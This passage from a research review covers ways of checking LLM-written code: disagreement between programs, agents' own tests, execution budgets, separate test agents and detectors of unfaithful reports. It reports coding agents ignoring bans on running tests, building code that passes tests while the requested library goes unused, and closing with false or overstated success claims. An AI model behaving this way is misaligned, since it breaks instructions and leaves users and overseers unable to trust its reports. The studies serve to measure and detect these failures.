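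Han and colleagues suggest that running code did worst here because the predicted outputs and the programs under test contain the same mistakes. Suppose the task is to add two numbers, but most of the programs multiply them. For the inputs 2 and 3, the majority output is 6, so the vote rejects the correct programs. Tracing pseudocode depends less on the programs, but the same model still interprets the problem in both methods. DuET's gains were also smaller with a stronger model on a harder benchmark, where it raised the score of the reasoning model QwQ-32B from 24.0 to 25.3 percent.

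### Incoherence: measuring disagreement between programs

If two programs for the same task return different outputs on the same input, at least one of them is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use such disagreements to estimate how often a model's code is wrong, without having to predict the right outputs.

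Let $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ be two programs that a model writes independently for a task, let X be a random input, and let f* be a correct program. The error E is the chance that a program gives a wrong output, and the incoherence I is the chance that the two programs disagree:

$$E = P(\Pi_1(X) \neq f^*(X)), \qquad I = P(\Pi_1(X) \neq \Pi_2(X))$$

The two programs can disagree only if the first is wrong, the second is wrong, or both are. The chance of disagreement is therefore at most the sum of their two chances of being wrong:

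$$I \leq E + E = 2E$$

If the programs disagree on 20 percent of inputs, the error must be at least 10 percent. Nobody needs f* to measure I.

The method takes four steps:

1. The model writes ten programs for the task.
2. A tool makes 1,000 inputs by altering existing ones, for instance by adding 1 to a number or deleting a character from a string.
3. For each input, a computer picks two of the programs at random, runs them and compares their outputs.
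4. The share of inputs on which they disagree is the estimated incoherence.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP. Among the tasks where a model's programs made errors, the method found disagreement between the programs in 66 percent on HumanEval and 69 percent on MBPP. Disagreement shows that the model makes mistakes on a task, but not which of the ten programs are wrong.

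Agreement was a weaker signal. When the method found no disagreement on a task, the average error was 5 percent on HumanEval, compared with 11 percent over all tasks. On MBPP it was 19 percent, compared with 30 percent.

Adding programs raised the detection rate more than adding inputs did. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the rate rose from 33 percent with two programs to 70 percent with ten and 82 percent with fifty, while the cost rose from $0.89 to $22.21. Increasing the inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the rate only from 66 to 72 percent. Greater randomness in the model's writing also helped because it made the programs more varied.

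Valentin and colleagues say that the method never raises a false alarm. This follows from the inequality, but only if every input has exactly one right output. If a request is ambiguous, as "return the median" is, two programs can disagree and both be right. Altering inputs can also produce some that the task doesn't allow, which correct programs may handle differently. In such cases the disagreement reveals an ambiguity in the task, which can be useful to know, but it doesn't show that either program is wrong.

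### When all the programs share a mistake

Incoherence can't detect a mistake that every program makes. Suppose some of ten rotation programs wrongly rotate the list left and the rest are correct. The table gives the error and incoherence on inputs where the direction matters, such as [1, 2, 3] with k = 1. The procedure can pick the same program twice, so with one wrong program the incoherence is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

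| Wrong programs, of 10 | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

Incoherence is the same whether one of the ten programs is wrong or nine are wrong in the same way. If all ten are wrong in the same way, incoherence is zero, as it is when all ten are right. The inequality still holds, but it gives only a lower bound on the error, and in this case that bound is zero.

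Some models repeat the same mistake across their programs much more than others. The longer version of *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) gives results for each model, and the table shows the HumanEval percentages for five of the models.

| Model | Average error | Tasks with errors where programs disagreed | Average error on tasks with no disagreement |
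|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.4 | 92 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 70 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.2 | 75 | 1.8 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3 | 30 | 6.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1 | 28 | 5.3 |

Claude 4 Opus made far fewer errors than Llama, but its programs usually made them together. When they all agreed, the average error was 6.0 percent, barely below the 6.3 percent for all tasks, so their agreement was almost no evidence that they were right. Not every accurate model has this problem. DeepSeek-R1 was nearly as accurate as Claude, and its programs disagreed on 75 percent of the tasks where they made errors.

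Missed cases are a likely source of shared mistakes. If a model never considers even-length lists, all ten of its median programs may share the same bug, in which case comparing their outputs on more inputs won't reveal it. Some of the remaining errors may come from unclear tasks or faulty reference programs, which Valentin and colleagues list as possible problems with the benchmarks.

Programs from several different models might disagree more often than programs from one. The inequality would still hold, with E as the average error of the programs in the mixture. Valentin and colleagues measured each model separately, so their results don't show how much mixing models would help. Gu and colleagues did find, though, that models share some blind spots when judging counterfeit programs.

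## What happens when coding agents choose their own checks?

A coding agent that runs its code can still approve a wrong repair, because the agent chooses its own checks and the repair may pass them. CodeSIM and SolidCoder follow a fixed procedure for when to run tests and what to do when one fails, whereas a coding agent decides both as it works, usually without seeing the tests that will grade the result.

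### How often do agents run tests?

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench problems. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, but GPT-5.2 averaged 2.0 runs in one agent program and Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 18.7 in another. Test runs late in an attempt passed more often than early ones, perhaps because the patches had improved or because the agents had settled on tests that their patches could pass.

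A test file can run without checking anything. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines the test files that agents wrote while attempting the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The files contained more statements that print values than assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. A print statement shows the real output, but the model still has to decide whether that output is right, which is the missing-oracle problem.

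Models that write more tests don't necessarily solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8 percent of all tasks and created a new test file on 2.4 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4 percent and created a new test file on 97.6 percent. These models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The agents started or stopped writing tests as requested on 37 to 93 percent of the tasks, depending on the model. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study counted only new Python files with names that marked them as tests, so an agent that wrote none could still run the project's existing tests or try out its code in other ways.

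### Repairing software without running it

Lin and colleagues restricted execution itself. They took the first 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite, another selection from the same benchmark. They gave all 200 to three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted every problem under five conditions, for 3,000 attempts in total:

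- no execution, where the prompt forbade running the project's tests or scripts and the packages that the project needs were missing;
- a budget of one test run;
- a budget of three test runs;
- unlimited runs, with a reminder that each one has a cost;
- unlimited runs with no reminder.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Agent and problem set | No execution | One run | Three runs | Reminder | Unlimited |
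|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Without running code, the two commercial agents solved 1.25 percentage points fewer problems than with unlimited runs, or 5 fewer out of 400. None of the individual differences was statistically significant. Claude Code used 56 to 62 percent fewer tokens and took about half as long. Codex used only 1 to 14 percent fewer tokens.

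A non-significant difference doesn't prove that running code makes no difference. The commercial agents solved 21 problems only with unlimited runs and 16 only without execution. If b and c are these two counts and n is the number of comparisons, a rough 95 percent interval for the benefit of execution is

$$\frac{c-b}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n} = \frac{21-16}{400} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{37}}{400}$$

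The range runs from a loss of 1.7 percentage points to a gain of 4.2. The upper end is about as large as SolidCoder's gain over CodeSIM with GPT-4o on CodeContests. Lin and colleagues also formally tested whether the two conditions were equivalent to within 5 points. Only one of the six combinations of agent and problem set passed, and they attribute the other five failures to the small number of problems.

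Agents could also still run some code under "no execution". They had a basic Python interpreter, so they could try out a formula or a standard function. Claude Code also ignored the ban at times, attempting about 0.8 test runs per problem, and roughly half of these produced a usable result. When the researchers blocked the test commands outright on Verified, Claude Code solved 63 percent of the problems, compared with 67 percent with unlimited runs. It exceeded the run budgets too. With a budget of one run, it attempted more than six per problem, so the budget columns show the effect of the instruction more than of a real limit.

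The models may also have seen the problems or their solutions in training, as OpenAI found for some problems in Verified. A model that remembers a fix has little need to test it. Lin and colleagues reply that the patches written with and without execution were identical for only 24 percent of Claude Code's problems and 1 percent of Codex's, but a model can remember what was wrong and write the fix differently each time. They also point out that Qwen's training data ended before Verified was released. This is weak evidence against memorization, because Verified is a selection from a benchmark published in 2023, whose problems already had public fixes on GitHub.

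The study used the first 100 problems of each set instead of a random sample, which adds another risk because neighbouring problems may resemble each other. Many repairs were also small. In 54 to 66 percent of their attempts, the commercial agents edited the code only once, which left little for a test run to improve. Lin and colleagues say running code may matter more for other work, such as making a program faster.

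OpenCode did best when it was allowed only one run, mainly because it then submitted a patch more often. With unlimited runs, it submitted a patch for only about half the problems. The researchers think test output used up the limited amount of text its model can take in.

Removing execution here did much less harm than replacing it with a simulator in SWE-World, which lowered the agent's score by about 8 percentage points. The agents and settings differ, but a wrong simulated result may do more damage than no result, because it may lead an agent to change good code.

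### Wrong repairs that passed the agent's own checks

The most important finding is about problems that an agent failed to solve both with and without execution. Of the problems where Claude Code ran a check after its first edit, 81 percent had a patch that passed at least one check and then failed the official tests. For Codex the figure was 100 percent. The agents had run the code, not imagined the results, but their checks didn't expose what was wrong, just as the faulty median function would pass tests on odd-length lists.

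For OpenCode, the figure was only 11 percent, and on nearly half of its failed problems it ran no check after editing. Its weaker model usually couldn't write a patch that passed even its own checks. A stronger model can keep working until its checks pass, so the errors that remain are mostly ones those checks can't detect.

Having at least one passing check is weak evidence, though. Claude Code ran about eight checks per failed problem, and the one that passed might have been an old test unrelated to the bug, or an early run followed by failures. The exact percentages are also unreliable, because the counts behind them conflict with the rest of the paper. They cover 84 failed problems for Claude Code and 55 for Codex, but another table gives 58 and 48. The figure of 84 can't be right, because Claude Code failed only 69 problems in total with unlimited runs.

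The share of individual runs that passed is more informative. After the first edit, 48.6 percent of Claude Code's checks passed on problems it solved in both conditions, compared with 40.7 percent on problems it failed in both. For Codex, the shares were 51.7 and 55.6 percent. As with a judge's approval, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is right by the ratio of the two rates, which is about 1.2 for Claude Code and 0.9 for Codex. A single passing run was therefore almost no evidence of a correct repair. These rates include checks on unfinished patches, and a pass on a final check might be stronger evidence.

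### Can an agent judge a patch by reading the code?

An agent might do better by studying a patch more carefully instead of running it. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a template for comparing two patches for the same bug. The agent had to write down what each patch changes, trace each relevant test through both versions, and either name a test with different results or conclude that there is none. It could search the project and run its own small scripts, but it couldn't run the project's code.

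One pair of patches should print the last two digits of a year. The first uses `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, and the second uses `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. Without the template, the agent assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function, which would make both patches print 76 for the year 476. With the template, it looked up the name and found that the same file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, so the first patch crashes.

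On 170 pairs chosen to be hard, the template raised accuracy from 78.2 to 88.8 percent and nearly tripled the number of steps. Most of the gain came from pairs with the same test results, where accuracy rose from 78.0 to 93.0 percent. Where the results differed, accuracy rose only from 78.6 to 82.9 percent, so the agent still missed about one difference in six.

In another test, the agent compared 200 patches with the developers' own fixes and could read the new tests. It was 93.0 percent accurate with the template and 87.0 percent without it. But a user with a new bug has no correct fix to compare against. The remaining mistakes resemble those GPT-4 made when it approved counterfeit programs. The agent assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed a library's behaviour from a name, or noticed a difference and wrongly dismissed it.

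Agents do much worse without a correct fix to compare against. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents whether a single patch would pass a project's tests, which they could read but not run. Half of the patches were correct, so guessing would score 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.5 percent of the time on problems from SWE-bench-Live and 65.5 percent of the time on problems from the harder DeepSWE, both recent collections.

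Those scores hide a strong bias towards approval. They imply that Opus rejected only 29 of the 64 wrong patches in SWE-bench-Live and 40 of the 100 in DeepSWE, but accepted more than 90 percent of the correct ones in both. Weaker models approved nearly everything. With a version of Ugare and Chandra's template, MiniMax M2.5 correctly rejected none of the wrong patches in DeepSWE. The small models that Farrag tested accepted only about 1 percent of faulty functions, but most of those functions had planted bugs. The wrong patches in SWE-bench-Live and DeepSWE came from agents working on large projects, and many probably looked right.

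He and colleagues also built AgInt, a system that requires the model to submit evidence before it can approve a patch. A control program accepts each finding only if it meets certain rules, such as citing a line that exists, and rejects an approval if the model has predicted that any test will fail. The program can't check whether the model understood the line it cited. With AgInt, Opus reached about 71 percent on both collections, but the researchers don't claim a real effect for Opus because the gains were small and they ran the comparison methods only once.

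### Separating the test from the repair

When one agent writes both a patch and its test, a single oversight can spoil both. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, give the two jobs to separate agents:

1. The Test agent reads the bug report and the faulty project and writes a test. It never sees a repair.
2. A control program runs the test on the faulty project, where it must fail. The agent gets up to five tries.
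3. The control program freezes the test. The Repair agent writes a patch and cannot edit the test.
4. If the patch passes, the control program submits it. If it fails, the Repair agent sees the output and can revise the patch up to five times, or submit it anyway if it thinks the test is wrong.

In one problem from the web framework Django, a function had to reject an argument of the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if the argument wasn't empty, so an empty list got through. The frozen test used an empty list and failed, and the Repair agent corrected the condition.

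Tao and colleagues built both agents on the same small model, Qwen3.5-35B, and trained each for its own job. The Test agent received rewards for writing tests that the developers' fix passed and that separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The Repair agent received the largest reward when its first patch was correct and a somewhat smaller one when it corrected the patch after feedback. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems solved with tests from different sources.

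| Source of the test | Untrained Repair agent | Trained Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Untrained Test agent | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained Test agent | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| The benchmark's own tests | 69.4 | 77.6 |

Both Repair agents did worse with tests from the untrained Test agent than with no test. Only 22.2 percent of the Test agent's attempts produced a test that failed on the faulty project and passed on the developers' fix. Training raised this to 62.2 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.8 percent. Requiring a test to fail on the faulty project doesn't guarantee that the test is right, because a test that demands the wrong behaviour will usually fail there too. The Repair agent may then change a good patch to pass the wrong test.

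The fully trained pair solved 11.4 percentage points more problems than the untrained Repair agent with no test. Training the Repair agent accounted for 7.1 points of this gain, before it was given any test, and adding the tests accounted for the other 4.3. The full system also used more computation.

The experiment shows that the quality of the tests matters. It doesn't show how much it helps to separate test writing from patch writing, because Tao and colleagues didn't include a version in which one agent, with the same training, wrote both. Sion and April's comparison is more direct evidence for separation, since a fresh session of the same model wrote tests that caught more planted faults. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that two agents can still misread a bug report in the same way.

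Separate tests also helped a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on Verified rose from 81.5 to 85.7 percent. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, its score rose only from 61.6 to 62.3 percent, although it reached 73.4 percent with the benchmark's own tests. Pro problems have an average of 14.4 tests for the requested change, compared with 3.0 in Verified. Each generated test targets only one behaviour, and Tao and colleagues suggest that it therefore misses others the change requires. Such omissions would be specification errors in Lee and Huang's terms.

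### Passing the tests without building what was asked

Even a large set of accurate tests can fail to check part of what was requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave GitHub's Copilot agent a working data table written for React, a toolkit for building web pages. They asked it to rebuild the table as a reusable library for another toolkit, Angular. To grade the result, they ran 222 tests on a demo page that was supposed to use the library.

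The agent made nine attempts with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six of the 18 attempts, it had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run the tests and see by name which ones passed, but it could not read their code.

Without access, the agent built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of the 222 tests. It checked its work with unit tests, which examine small pieces of code separately and didn't cover how the table responds to a user. In one attempt, Claude considered testing the library in a browser but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic". That library failed 33 tests.

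With access to the tests, the agent ran them in eleven of the twelve attempts and passed 221 or 222 tests each time. But in seven of these attempts, the demo page had its own code for functions such as sorting rows or resizing columns, and the library's version was unused or missing. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 attempt, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a Claude attempt where the demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

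For half of the twelve attempts, the instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal". Claude built a working library in all three attempts with this warning, but in only one of three without it. GPT-5.5 left parts of the library unused in both of the attempts where it had the warning and ran the tests. One task and 18 attempts are too few to show how common the problem is. The tests would also have caught the problem if they had included the researchers' later check, which was to disable the library and see whether anything failed.

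GPT-5.5's closing messages did not reveal the problem. One listed the reusable parts it had built and reported "222 passed". Ma and colleagues recorded a score of 221 for this attempt, and all the code was in a single 1,758-line file, with no library.

### Reports of checks that did not happen

Users who don't follow each step of an agent's work rely on its closing message. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for claims in these messages that were false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. They used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They first took 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, and sorted them into overlapping categories.

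| Problem | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | The agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and said it "should start normally". It hung when the user tried it. |
| Misreported observations | 45 | The agent filtered a code checker's output down to one summary line and reported "All clean". |
| Faulty explanations | 42 | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without ruling out the others. |
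| Misattributed evidence | 28 | The agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the old one. |

Few, if any, of the claims in this list describe checks that never happened. Only 13 of the 339 misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed, and another 21 misreported what a check had found. In 56 claims, the agent treated a real edit or check as proof of something it didn't establish, as with the plugin. Every claim in this set came from a complaint, so the counts favour problems that users notice, such as a plugin that hangs, over those they may never discover, such as a test the agent didn't run.

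To estimate how common unfaithful reports are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 conversations from the same collection. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37 percent. These claims include minor errors, such as a wrong count, and statements that went beyond the evidence but may have been true. The conversations come from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, so the rate may differ in company software.

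Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared agents' closing messages directly with logs of the commands they had run. He tested 14 combinations of agent program and model, each on six small tasks three times. One of his measures counts runs in which the agent

- claimed that tests passed without having run any,
- executed a destructive command and didn't mention it, or
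- edited files and then said almost nothing.

Google's Gemini CLI did one of these things in 5 of its 18 runs and Claude Code did in 2, while most combinations never did. Parikh counts the three together, so the number of false claims about tests could be anywhere from zero to these totals. Invented test results therefore seem uncommon in this small sample, though a rare problem could easily fail to appear in 18 runs per combination.

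Software can find many unfaithful claims by comparing reports with logs. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra and a guide to the patterns they had found. On 2,356 claims from the random sample, it flagged 87 percent of the unfaithful ones, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 60 percent of them, and 79 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers designed the detector and labelled the claims, so some of its advantage may come from using their definition of an unfaithful claim.

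### Matching the remedy to the error

An agent can wrongly tell a user that its code works because it mispredicted a run, chose a poor test or reported something that didn't happen. The faulty median function, which returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] instead of the 2.5 the user expects, can illustrate all three.

| Error | What the agent reports | What happened | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken prediction | "For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 2.5" | The agent traced the code in text and made a mistake | Running the function on that input |
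| Poor test | "All tests pass" | The agent ran tests on odd-length lists only | A test with an even-length list and the right answer |
| False report | "I ran it on [1, 2, 3, 4] and got 2.5" | The agent never ran the function on that list | The log of commands and outputs |

A log can correctly show that every test passed even when the tests are poor. Better tests don't prevent false reports if the agent doesn't run them. An agent may also wrongly predict that a test will pass and then report that it saw the test pass. The log would show that the agent never ran the test, but someone would have to run it to find out that the prediction was wrong.

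A system can guard against an agent's mistaken predictions and false reports by not accepting the agent's word that something happened. He and colleagues used this rule when they let agents run code to confirm suspected crashes. The agent submits a small program that should trigger the crash, and the control program runs it and records the result. They tested this on 142 pairs of Java programs, each with a faulty version and a corrected one. The control program confirmed a crash in every faulty version and in none of the corrected ones, although the agent had submitted programs that supposedly triggered crashes in 138 of the corrected versions.

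The control program can recognise a crash at a known line without an oracle, but not a wrong median.
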